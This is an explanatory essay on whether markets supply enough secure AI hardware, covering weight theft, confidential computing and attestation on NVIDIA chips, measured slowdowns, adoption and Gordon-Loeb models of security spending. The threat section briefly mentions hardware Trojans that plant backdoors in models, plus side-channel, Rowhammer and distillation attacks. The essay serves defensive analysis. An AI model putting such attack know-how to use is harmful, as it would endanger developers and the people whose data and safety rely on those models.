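# Economic incentives for secure AI hardware, and whether markets will supply enough of it

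## What is secure AI hardware, and what would it mean for a market to supply too little?

Secure AI hardware means chips and servers with built-in features that resist theft, spying and tampering, as opposed to software or guards added around them. The most important component is the AI accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw 3D scenes, but others, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), are built almost entirely for machine learning. Developers use accelerators both to train large models and to run them for customers. Protecting this hardware takes design effort, time and chip area, and it slows the chips down, so somebody has to decide how much protection to pay for.

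In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues left open whether changing risks would "provide sufficient incentive for a major overhaul of hardware security", and whether policy could encourage people to use secure processors despite their higher price. They thought AI's reliance on specialised chips would help, because securing a specialised chip is easier than securing every computer. But secure processors cost significantly more than ordinary ones, and as far as they knew, nobody had developed one for AI. NVIDIA now offers such protection on its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin platforms, according to its *What Is Confidential Computing?*, but the question about incentives is still open.

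### What an attacker might want

The most valuable thing on the chip is usually the set of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them avoids the cost of training. Scott Best of the chip-technology company Rambus told the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering that adversaries could install stolen weights in their own processor and "immediately have your functionality". Theft can also affect the public. A developer that serves a model over the internet can filter requests and ban abusive users, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without those safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that stolen weights could circulate without such mitigations, and lists amateur hackers and nation-states among the likely thieves.

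Customers' data are another target for attackers. A hospital or bank using a rented model sends it patient records or transactions, which sit unprotected in an ordinary server's memory while the model processes them.

Some attackers aim to do damage rather than steal. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes how a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit hidden in a chip, could corrupt a model or plant a backdoor in it.

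AI hardware is also physically stolen. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) reported expert estimates that thieves had taken over $100 million of data-centre components since June 2026. *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the industry's theft problem at $150 million. Locked warehouses may do more to prevent these losses than any security feature built into the chips.

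Chip security also doesn't prevent distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers, without needing access to the weights. US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The more capability a rival can get this way, the less a developer gains from securing the chip.

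### Four kinds of attacker

Cloud companies often rent one server to several customers, and one of them may try to break out of its allotted share. *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in August 2026 researchers used flaws in the memory of this workstation GPU to take full control of the host computer. The card is not a data-centre accelerator, but the attack shows that a GPU can give an attacker access to the rest of the machine.

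The operator of an ordinary server can read everything on it, and so can an intruder who has taken over the operator's systems. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes distrust among three parties: the model's owner fears that the operator will copy the weights, the operator fears that the tenant's software is malicious, and the customer who supplies the data trusts neither the operator nor the model's owner.

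**An attacker with physical access** could be a technician or a burglar with time alone in the server room. Researchers have extracted entire models by reading the unencrypted traffic between processor and GPU, an attack that *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* cites. Other attacks exploit a side channel, an unintended signal such as power use or timing that reveals what a chip is processing.

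An attacker may swap or alter hardware on its way to the data centre, or insert malicious code into the vendor's own files. Brundage and colleagues added that the manufacturer itself might weaken the product.

### The protective parts

A root of trust is a small circuit that holds secret keys and is the starting point for a chip's other security checks. Each NVIDIA data-centre GPU that supports these features has its own key pair, with a certificate that lets an outsider tell a genuine chip from an imitation. In secure boot, the chip checks the maker's signature on the first piece of firmware, its lowest-level software, before running it, and each piece then checks the next. Measured boot records a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece as it loads, so that a third party can later find out what the machine is running.

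Memory encryption scrambles data on its way into memory and unscrambles it on the way back, so an attacker tapping the memory lines can't read it. The attacker could still alter the scrambled data or replace it with an old copy unless the chip also has integrity protection. However, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in GPU memory, NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators control which code may read the fast memory beside the processor but don't encrypt its contents. The chip reads weights from that memory on every pass through the model, and encrypting each access would slow it too much.

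A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a chip whose data and code are shielded from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. On current systems it spans the main processor and the GPU, and the links between them are encrypted. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement proving what hardware it is running on and what software it is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this arrangement in detail. Confidential computing means running work inside an attested TEE.

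Tamper resistance addresses attacks by people with physical access to the hardware. Cheap forms include seals that show when somebody has opened a case, and circuit layouts that are hard to read under a microscope. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more extensive design, in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor that can check or restrict how the chip is used.

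### An example: running a secret model on a rented chip

Suppose a developer wants to run a valuable model on chips rented from a cloud company it does not trust. The steps below combine a design from NVIDIA with one from *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

1. The developer encrypts the weights, puts the key on a key server under its own control, and uploads the scrambled file to the cloud company's storage. Staff there can copy the file but cannot read it.
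2. The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off software computer inside a TEE. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads.
3. A small program in the virtual machine asks the key server for the key. It sends signed reports on the state of the processor and the GPU, together with a fresh public key that it has just made.
4. The key server has a verifier check the signatures and compare the fingerprints with a list of known-good values. The verifier may pass part of this job to a service that NVIDIA or Intel runs.
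5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the fresh public key and sends it over. Only the virtual machine has the private half, so an operator who intercepts the message gains nothing.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area, and the model starts work.

The cloud company has now hosted a model it cannot read. It can still switch the model off, because the operator controls launch and availability, as NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* acknowledges. NVIDIA recommends the same sequence for models that run on a customer's own premises, where the customer is the operator.

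Small choices, such as where the developer stores the key, can undo the scheme. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the key is left with the cloud company's own key service, a hijacked administrator account could rewrite the access rules and decrypt the weights. A thief could also keep the encrypted file for years in the hope that somebody breaks the cipher. Weights left unprotected during fine-tuning can be stolen at that stage, however well the developer guards them later, so *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for equivalent protection during fine-tuning.

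The developer now has to trust the chip makers and the verifier instead of the cloud company's staff. The AI company Cohere sells a service of this kind, and its *Security Model* lists what a customer must still trust: the main processor's hardware and firmware, NVIDIA's GPU and its firmware, and Intel's attestation service. If a chip's signing key leaked, an attacker could forge a clean report, and the key server would send its key to the wrong machine.

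### Who decides, who pays, and who just lives with the result

No company can supply all this alone. Chip designers choose what goes into the root of trust and which links the accelerator encrypts. Memory makers supply the parts that hold the weights while a model runs. Hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres, decide which servers to buy and whether to offer the protected mode. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, describes Microsoft's and Google's confidential-computing services as essentially joint products of hardware vendors and cloud operators. AI developers decide whether to use the protected mode, and their customers can demand it or buy from another developer.

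Other people affected by the hardware's security have no say in which hardware is bought. A stolen model can be used in a cyberattack on someone who never bought or rented a chip, and a hospital's AI system can leak the records of a patient who did not choose the server.

Security circuits take up chip area, use power and add delay, as Mike Borza of the chip-design firm Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering. Some designers encrypt memory but leave out integrity protection to save money, he said, although security experts generally regard that as a risk. Engineers also need time to design and test the features, and that time may be the biggest burden for a company racing to release its next chip. Tightening the security built into an AI chip can mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), and repairing a flaw can push back a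 release. Users also lose some speed and have to run or rent a key server, and their engineers lose debugging tools that a TEE switches off by design.

### What "too little" means

Economists would judge the amount of security by asking what one more unit of it costs and whom it benefits. This method carries over from older work on computer security. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economics paper on AI supply chains, notes that incentives in AI and computer security can be structurally similar.

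Let s be the level of hardware security and C(s) its cost. Let P(s) be the benefit to the parties who decide or pay, and E(s) the benefit to everybody else. A prime marks the change from one more unit. The paying parties, if they act sensibly and together, add security until

P′(s) = C′(s).

Society as a whole gains from going on until

P′(s) + E′(s) = C′(s).

Underprovision means that supply stops while P′(s) + E′(s) still exceeds C′(s). Another dollar spent on security would save society more than a dollar, but nobody spends it. Because the parties are separate firms, they may fail to act together, and supply can then fall short of even the first condition.

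A hypothetical chip feature costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of weight theft by one percentage point. The developer would lose $500 million in a theft, so the feature is worth $5 million a year to the developer, which declines to buy it. If outsiders would lose another $1 billion, the feature is worth $15 million a year to society, and the market has supplied too little security. If outsiders would lose only $300 million, the feature is worth $8 million a year to society, which is less than it costs, and the developer was right not to buy it.

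If the developer's own loss rises to $1.2 billion, the feature is worth $12 million a year to the developer, which then buys it for its own sake, and outsiders are protected for free. So an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision, does not prove underprovision either. At the margin, it has to be large enough to change how much security is worth buying.

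This is why a successful attack on a chip doesn't by itself show that the market supplies too little security. No one can buy perfectly secure hardware. One expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* remarked that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a hardened device for storing keys) they could obtain. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, has a more modest goal, which is to make reading a TEE's contents "not an economically or logically viable attack". Cohere openly excludes invasive chip probing and power analysis from its guarantees. Leaving out those attacks could be a sensible way to save money on protecting a model worth a few million dollars, but a bad one for a model that a government would spend a fortune to steal. To show undersupply, a critic has to identify a fix, give its price,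 and estimate the harm it would prevent, including harm to third parties.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is also weak evidence about whether the market supplies enough security. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed, and a company that discovers one may have good reasons not to disclose it.

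## Who gains commercially from secure AI chips, and what do they already buy?

Companies' purchases are better evidence of their incentives than the public record of thefts, which is thin. The market for confidential computing on AI chips began very small. NVIDIA started researching it around 2019 because one customer asked, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an explainer that draws on an October 2025 industry workshop. Apple and Google now use the resulting technology, and several cloud providers sell it.

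### What each buyer gets

The leading AI developers need more chips than any one supplier can rent them. elsiejang1 notes that in November 2025 Anthropic became the first to have partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft at once. Lambda, a smaller cloud company, says it is rarely the only provider for customers of that size. Each additional provider adds more staff who might copy the developer's model weights. A developer that can keep providers from accessing its weights can rent wherever chips are available, and when chips are scarce, that freedom may be worth more to it than the security itself.

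Protection also lets a developer sell models to run on customers' own machines, which it would otherwise avoid. Most proprietary models reach customers through the developer's own online service, because installing a model on a customer's machines means handing over the weights. NVIDIA has published a design for such installations, which it says protects the developer's model while letting the customer keep its data in-house and depend less on pay-per-use pricing. SpaceXAI offers its models this way on Dell servers, and the voice-AI company Deepgram does something similar with the security firm Fortanix, according to NVIDIA. In these deals security brings in revenue, which is probably easier to justify inside a company than avoiding a loss, because the company can count its sales but not the thefts it prevented.

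Secure AI chips bring cloud companies customers who would otherwise stay away. Apple is the clearest case. In 2024 it launched Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026 it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would also run the service on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, which gave Google work that Apple had previously kept in-house. Apple demanded more than the standard product. It keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the fleet, and for components that could leak user data it requires attestation from at least two unrelated vendors' roots of trust. Few customers have the bargaining power to get terms like these, or the engineers to check them.

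Newer cloud companies may have more to gain, because they can offer customers proof of security in place of a long reputation. Lambda advertises attestation to customers with "stringent security requirements". CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale support NVIDIA's confidential mode too, as does Microsoft, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

Secure chips could let hospitals and banks use strong models on data they are not allowed to expose. NVIDIA reports that worries about privacy and trust often slow or block AI adoption. But these buyers have other options that don't need a special chip. Haslam (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* that some large AI users have come to rely on contracts that forbid the provider to keep their data, and on air-gapped servers, which have no connection to outside networks.

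The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026) objects that contracts and certificates are "governance assurances not cryptographic guarantees". That is true, but a bank that can sue over a broken contract may find the assurance good enough. So the value of confidential computing to a hospital is its improvement over the next best way of guarding patient records. That improvement could be worth much less than the records themselves.

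The last group of buyers wants to combine data that no member may show to the others. For example, a criminal can spread transactions over several banks so that none of them sees the pattern. The banks can look for it together by sending encrypted records to an attested TEE that releases only the result of an agreed analysis. elsiejang1 describes this use and a medical one, in which hospitals, laboratories and drug companies pool patient data for research. A contract is a weaker substitute here, because each bank would have to trust either its competitors or a middleman with the raw records.

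### What the chip designer gets

NVIDIA has its own reasons to supply security features. If fear of leaks stops a bank from building an AI system, NVIDIA loses the chip sale, so a feature that eases that fear can pay for itself even at no extra charge. At a company event in Berlin in October 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang named security as one of the things holding AI back, alongside deployment speed, power and the difficulty of putting company data to work. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia turns the AI factory into a product*, interprets the event as a move from selling AI's most important component to selling a complete way of operating AI. Security features are also good advertising. When Apple signed up, NVIDIA presented the deal as evidence of a broader shift in AI infrastructure.

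There is less evidence that NVIDIA earns a higher price for the feature. It builds the protection into every Blackwell data-centre GPU of the supported types, so any premium is included in the price of the chip and can't be seen separately. Buyers who never switch the protection on also share the cost of designing it.

The same mechanisms also protect the chip's designer. Secure boot blocks firmware written by customers and rivals as well as by attackers. Gu, Valdez and colleagues add in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that NVIDIA ships most of the relevant code only in a form that people can't easily read. It is a reasonable guess that NVIDIA values this protection for its own designs.

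NVIDIA has not published full specifications for the system, which makes it hard for buyers to evaluate. Gu's team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to piece together how it works from patents, white papers and intercepted messages between components, so an ordinary hospital has little hope of judging it.

Customer lock-in is another possible motive. A customer writes its key server's rules around the attestation reports of one vendor's chips, and has to redo much of this work if it switches to another vendor. The Confidential Computing Consortium, in its advice to the UK government, asked for research on making reports from AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA interchangeable, which suggests they aren't yet.

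NVIDIA's control over secure AI hardware has been incomplete because the protection on its Hopper GPUs works only alongside a protected CPU from Intel or AMD. NVIDIA relies less on those companies in its newest racks, where it also makes the CPUs.

### From one GPU to a whole rack

NVIDIA gave selected customers early access to confidential computing on its Hopper-generation H100 chip in July 2023. General access followed in April 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute*, a dated list of its posts. At first the mode covered one GPU at a time, which suits small models. Large models need several GPUs that constantly exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between chips.

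In April 2025 NVIDIA released a version of its confidential computing feature for servers with eight Hopper GPUs, but left the NVLink traffic unencrypted "to improve performance". The customers who most needed the feature were running the largest models, and encrypting that traffic would also have slowed them the most.

Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts the traffic between up to eight GPUs. Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, extends this protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including the links between them. VentureBeat calls it the first rack-scale platform to do this.

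In October 2026 NVIDIA added a way to use confidential computing on "bare metal", where the customer rents a whole server and runs its own software directly on it. Earlier versions ran the work inside a virtual machine or a container, which is a lighter software environment. NVIDIA aimed the new option at developers of frontier models, who prefer to control the whole machine, and Sina reports that Cohere plans to use it in its Model Vault service. NVIDIA also extended confidential computing to the rack-sized version of Blackwell, and Google Cloud is offering it on that system.

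So the product has improved quickly, mostly in ways that help the buyers with the biggest models, as one would expect if commercial demand were driving the improvement.

### What protection costs in speed

NVIDIA advertises confidential computing at "up to 98%" of normal speed. The figure comes from its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, which compares a large Qwen model on Blackwell-generation B300 chips with the protection on and off, across fourteen combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Throughput, the amount of text produced per second, fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, with a median of 3.5%. Only two combinations reached 98% of normal speed. These losses are small, but NVIDIA ran the test on software specially tuned for the protected mode.

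Other people's measurements vary far more because of how the protection works. Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed. Yin and Wang (2026) measured it at 99.8% of normal on a B300. But everything that crosses between the main processor and the GPU slows down, including a bare instruction to start a calculation, because the machine has to encrypt it, copy it through a staging area and decrypt it on the other side.

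*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measures how much protection slows down work on an AI chip. On a B200 chip, sending one instruction took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Confidential.ai, the company that ran the tests, then simulated one step of text generation, which took about 181 instructions. When the software sent them one by one, the step took 2.41 times as long with protection as without it. When the software recorded them all as a single package and replayed it on the same chip, the protected step took only 4% longer.

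Protected mode can also slow serving software that nobody has adapted to it. After each step, the main processor reads back a tiny piece of output. Normally it prepares the next step while the copy finishes, but in protected mode it may have to stop and wait. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain that two tuned programs avoid this by having a separate worker wait instead. With those programs, the delay between one piece of text and the next rose by as little as 1%. With an untuned program, it rose by about 30% on a busy system and more than doubled on a quiet one.

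Two papers test the older H100: *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, and *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), by researchers at IBM and the University of Murcia. Both measure the throughput gap relative to the slower, protected system, which makes the gap look larger. The table converts their results into the share of normal throughput that a user loses.

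| Measured by | Chip | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | Serving a large model, tuned software | 1.0–7.5% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* | B200 | Serving, tuned software | about 1–3% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* | B200 | Serving, standard software | 30–40% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 and RTX Pro 6000 | Serving | 13–27% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Serving at a fixed request rate | about 15–17% |
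| *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* | H100 | Serving while swapping models in and out | about 31–41% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* | B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200 | Training on eight GPUs | 18–32% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since the models, software and loads differ. Some of the testers also have a stake in the results. Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, sells confidential AI services, as does Phala, where Yin and Wang work. Both companies would presumably like the performance loss to look small, which makes the double-digit losses their staff reported more believable.

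NVIDIA also promises that customers can turn the protection on without changing their code. They can, but the effect on speed depends on their serving software. Customers whose software is already well tuned keep most of their speed, while others may lose a third of their throughput, at least until somebody fixes the software. Wang and colleagues suggest that operators of similar H100 systems start by reserving 15–25% more capacity. That is a lot of extra capacity for a company that can't get enough chips and has never experienced the theft it would be protecting against.

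### AMD, Google and Amazon

In early 2026, elsiejang1 concluded from public documents that NVIDIA's GPUs were the only accelerators with confidential computing on the chip itself.

AMD's Instinct GPUs could join the protected area of an AMD CPU through an encrypted and authenticated link, but they had no protected area of their own, so their security depended on the CPU and the link. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this kind of arrangement as a fallback that may leak through side channels. For its rack-sized Helios system, AMD has placed more emphasis on open standards for connecting chips, according to VentureBeat, whereas NVIDIA designs confidential computing into each component.

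Google's seventh-generation TPU has a root of trust, secure boot and locked-down testing ports, but no hardware encryption of its memory. Amazon's Trainium is similar. Amazon uses its Nitro system to isolate customers from one another and from its own staff, and can check the software before releasing the key to a model's weights. However, Nitro's protected areas have traditionally covered only the main processor.

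Memory encryption alone is a slightly unfair test, because NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell don't encrypt the fast memory beside the GPU either. Unlike the others, NVIDIA combines memory that the host can't read, encrypted links, and a report that the accelerator signs itself.

Demand inside Google was apparently not enough to get confidential computing for TPUs onto the company's plans. In May 2024 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, listed TPUs with confidential computing in the highest security level of its safety framework. At the workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed that TPUs still did not support it and told elsiejang1 that more demand might get it onto the company's plans.

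Outside customers have not insisted on confidential computing on the chip either. Anthropic, one of the best-informed buyers in the market, co-wrote a paper recommending protection inside the accelerator, yet it trains and runs its models on TPUs and Trainium as well as on NVIDIA's chips. It may protect its weights on TPUs and Trainium in other ways, but it evidently considers confidential computing on the chip desirable rather than essential, since it buys capacity without it.

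### Sharing the cost of the basics

Competitors have worked together on some parts of chip security that give no company much of an edge. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust. They did so through the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares designs for data-centre equipment. A chip maker can build Caliptra into a processor or accelerator, and anyone can inspect the design.

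A hyperscaler buys chips from many suppliers, and if each has its own secret root of trust, the hyperscaler has to examine each one separately. A common design such as Caliptra gives it only one to examine, and the chip makers share the cost of getting it right. They give up little by cooperating, because hardly anybody chooses an accelerator for its root of trust. But Caliptra provides only the root of trust. It does not encrypt a model's weights in memory or shield a running program from the machine's operator, so a chip can include it and still lack confidential computing.

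The Open Compute Project applied the same idea to firmware in 2023 with a programme called S.A.F.E. A device maker has an approved outside firm review its firmware, and the reviewer publishes a short report that all buyers can use. Without the programme, every large buyer would have to arrange its own review, and small buyers would mostly have none. Each review covers one version of the firmware, so the maker needs another when the code changes.

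### How often do customers switch it on?

Operators of Hopper GPUs don't necessarily use confidential computing. It is a setting that takes effect only after the GPU restarts, and with it off, the chip works as an ordinary GPU.

The most quoted adoption figures come from a survey by the market-research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, released in December 2025. It found that 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing, with only 18% using it in production and the other 57% running pilots. VentureBeat, which reported the results, gave no sample size, and the consortium exists to promote the technology. The survey covered confidential computing in general, which has been available on ordinary processors for years, so a company could count as an adopter without owning any AI chips. The 18% is a poor guide to how many AI accelerators run in protected mode, and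 the true share could well be much lower.

The survey also found that 84% of respondents had trouble validating attestation reports, and 75% named a shortage of skills as an obstacle. Both problems fall hardest on small buyers. They are more likely to shrink over time than a flaw in the chip would be, because cloud companies can sell validation as a service.

NVIDIA lists adopters and success stories on its product page but doesn't say how many chips run in secure mode. Apple shows that a very large deployment is possible. The wider industry's attitude to security is harder to judge. In *Nvidia built the AI factory* (2026), the analyst Kerravala observes that everyone has agreed during the AI boom that security matters, but few have put it first.

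### How much of the demand comes from law?

On 29 January 2026 the UK government published *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information tied to a research programme on protecting model weights and other sensitive assets. Among other technical questions, the government asked who the likely customers for enhanced security were, how much risk they would accept, and what level of investment the threats justified. Officials were already planning the research, but they evidently did not assume there would be customers.

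In its reply of 27 February, the Confidential Computing Consortium named organisations with valuable models or highly sensitive data as the main customers, especially in the public sector, defence and health care. It described adoption as "increasingly driven by regulatory enforcement", citing the EU's rules on the digital resilience of financial firms, the EU AI Act and British data-protection law. It also gave two commercial reasons, the risk of sharing accelerators with strangers and the wish to sell proprietary models across borders. It gave no figures for any of these and did not answer the questions about risk appetite and investment. The consortium's members include companies that sell the technology, and they may emphasise regulation because it is easier to sell to customers who must comply than to those who might only benefit.

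A rough test of the claim is to ask who would still buy secure chips without the laws. AI developers would, since their weights are worth protecting regardless of regulation. Apple probably would too, since privacy is part of what it sells, and it gives users' privacy as its reason without mentioning a legal duty. Hospitals and banks would still want to avoid scandals, but many would surely spend less.

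Privacy rules create demand for TEEs among banks that want to pool their data to find fraud, because the rules stop them from sharing customers' records directly. No law requires banks to search for fraud together in a TEE, and the banks themselves gain from catching it. Without the privacy rules, though, they could get much of that gain more cheaply with an ordinary shared database.

Legal demand for security does not necessarily create demand for secure chips. Data-protection law generally requires security appropriate to the risk without specifying the method, so an air-gapped server may satisfy it as well as a secure chip would. NVIDIA cautions that confidential computing can support a customer's data protection but does not certify that a workload complies.

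A chip designer earns the same from a customer who buys security to comply with regulations as from one who wants it for engineering reasons, but the two sales are different evidence about the market. In the earlier formula, a fine for leaking patient records moves some of the patients' loss from E(s), the benefit to outsiders, to P(s), the benefit to those who pay. If hospitals buy protected chips because of such fines, that is evidence that liability works, and weaker evidence that a market without liability would have supplied the same protection. Data-protection fines do not shift the losses of people harmed by cyberattacks carried out with stolen models in a comparable way.

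## How large are the private incentives in money?

A fine or a lawsuit leads a company to buy more security only if the extra protection lowers its risk enough to justify the price. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out the standard way to calculate how much security is worth buying. Its model covers one firm protecting one set of information, which could be a customer list or a set of model weights.

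### What a firm would spend to protect itself

Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm buys no extra protection. Let L be the cost of a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anybody attacks at all, so a $2 billion theft that somebody has a 50% chance of attempting gives an L of $1 billion. The firm spends z on security. In the simplest version, the attack's chance of success falls to v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. The firm chooses z to minimise

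vL/(αz + 1) + z.

The first term is the expected loss that remains, and the second is the security bill. One more dollar of spending cuts the first term by αvL/(αz + 1)² dollars. The firm should stop when that saving has fallen to one dollar, which happens at

z* = (√(αvL) − 1)/α.

If αvL is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, and the firm should spend nothing.

Suppose somebody is certain to try to steal a developer's weights this year, the attempt has a 10% chance of success, and a theft would cost the developer $1 billion. Let α be 1 per $10 million, so that the first $10 million of spending halves the risk. Without protection, the expected loss is $100 million a year. The formula then gives optimal spending of about $22 million, which cuts the chance of theft to 3.2%. Another $10 million would reduce the expected loss by less than $8 million, so a sensible developer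 stops there and accepts the remaining annual risk of losing $1 billion.

The chance of attack is the hardest of these inputs to estimate. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge there is no simple procedure for estimating it, and the public record of weight thefts is too sparse to help. If the yearly chance of theft is 2% instead of 10%, the best budget falls from $22 million to about $4 million.

### Adding other people's losses

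Suppose the same theft would also cost outsiders $9 billion, bringing society's total loss to $10 billion. The formula then gives a security budget of $90 million, which lowers the chance of theft to 1%. The developer still spends $22 million because it doesn't bear the outsiders' losses. At that level, security and expected losses together cost society $338 million a year, compared with $190 million at the larger budget, so underspending wastes about $148 million a year.

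The total loss is ten times the developer's own, but the right budget is only about four times as large. Each extra dollar of protection does less than the one before, and its value falls with the square of αz + 1. To justify making a theft half as likely, the loss has to be four times as large. If D is the damage to outsiders, the difference between what society wants and what the developer spends is

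√(v/α) × (√(L + D) − √L).

For large D, the right budget grows roughly with the square root of the total loss. If the total loss were $100 billion, the right budget would be about $306 million. The estimate of outside harm is therefore less critical than it first appears, because an official who overestimates the total loss fourfold only roughly doubles the budget.

The square-root relationship depends on how fast the returns to protection diminish. Gordon and Loeb also consider a second formula, in which the chance of success falls to v^(αz + 1), so each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage. If every $10 million halves the risk, the developer in the example spends $28 million, while the best budget for society is $61 million. The difference is half as large as before, and each tenfold increase in the total loss adds only another $33 million to the right budget. Willemson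 objects in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that there is no reason to think either formula describes any real system. This matters a great deal for AI chips because the amount of undersupply depends on how fast returns diminish as well as on the size of the harm.

The second formula also implies, oddly, that a firm should give up protecting a secret that is very exposed. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is between about 10% and 70%. They describe a firm trying to sell one of its businesses, where so many people know about the sale that watching them all would cost too much. Similarly, if a developer's staff can copy the weights to dozens of laptops, protected chips will do little for the developer until it has closed the other routes.

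### The 37% rule

Gordon and Loeb proved that for both formulas, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL. The limit is 25% for the version used above, and the developer in the example spends 22%.

*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge 2012) proves the 37% limit for any log-convex curve, meaning one on which each extra dollar removes the same or a smaller percentage of the remaining risk. This shape is plausible when a firm can choose among many independent protections, buys the most cost-effective ones first and can buy a fraction of each. In the proof, R is the expected loss that remains at the best budget z*. At that budget, one more dollar removes exactly one dollar of expected loss, which is a fraction 1/R of what is left. Earlier dollars removed at least as large a fraction, so the original expected loss vL must be at least R·e^(z*/R). With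 r standing for z*/R, this means z* is at most vL·r·e^(−r), and r·e^(−r) is never larger than 1/e, or about 37%.

Chip security often doesn't meet these conditions. A designer can't buy part of a root of trust, and redesigning a chip costs the same however many customers use the result. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm already has some security in place and faces no new fixed costs. If it faces a fixed cost, the best budget can exceed the limit, or the firm may buy nothing. In the example, a single feature that costs $60 million and removes 90% of the $100 million expected loss is worth buying, even though it costs 60% of that loss.

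Willemson found that the limit can fail even without fixed costs. If each dollar of protection reduces the risk by almost the same amount until the risk is gone, returns barely diminish, so the firm should buy nearly all the protection available. Willemson built curves that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. After slightly relaxing a technical condition on smoothness, he reached almost 100%.

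The original model also treats the attack as a single event that the firm can't influence. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that come in bunches. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, add an attacker who can try repeatedly and who stops when success is so unlikely that the expected gain from another attempt is less than its cost.

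In one example, a breach is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the defender 10, while each attempt costs the attacker 1. An attempt initially has a 75% chance of success. The attacker gives up once that chance falls below about 9.5%, and lowering it that far costs the defender about 6.9. The original formula gives a budget of only 1.7 for the same numbers. Partial defenses work poorly here because the attacker makes about twice as many attempts when each has a 24% chance of success as when each has a 75% chance, although the overall chance of a breach still falls.

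The cost of deterring an attacker rises roughly in proportion to what the attacker stands to gain. A foreign government might value a model at far more than the developer would lose if it were stolen. It would then be in the developer's own interest to deter ordinary criminals but not the government, though outsiders might well want the government deterred too.

Gordon and Loeb also leave out losses large enough to ruin the firm, and write that their model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets". *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* uses their first formula to describe the cost of AI mistakes and also excludes catastrophic risks. The $90 million in the example is therefore best read as a minimum. People who fear a disaster will usually pay more than its expected cost to avoid it.

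### What a slower chip costs

These formulas treat security as something a firm buys with money. On AI chips, much of the price is lost speed, and a large fleet makes even a small loss expensive. If the fleet costs F a year and protection slows it by a fraction s, the slowdown costs about sF. To pay for itself by preventing theft, the protection must cut the yearly chance of theft by at least

sF/L,

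where L is now simply the cost of a theft.

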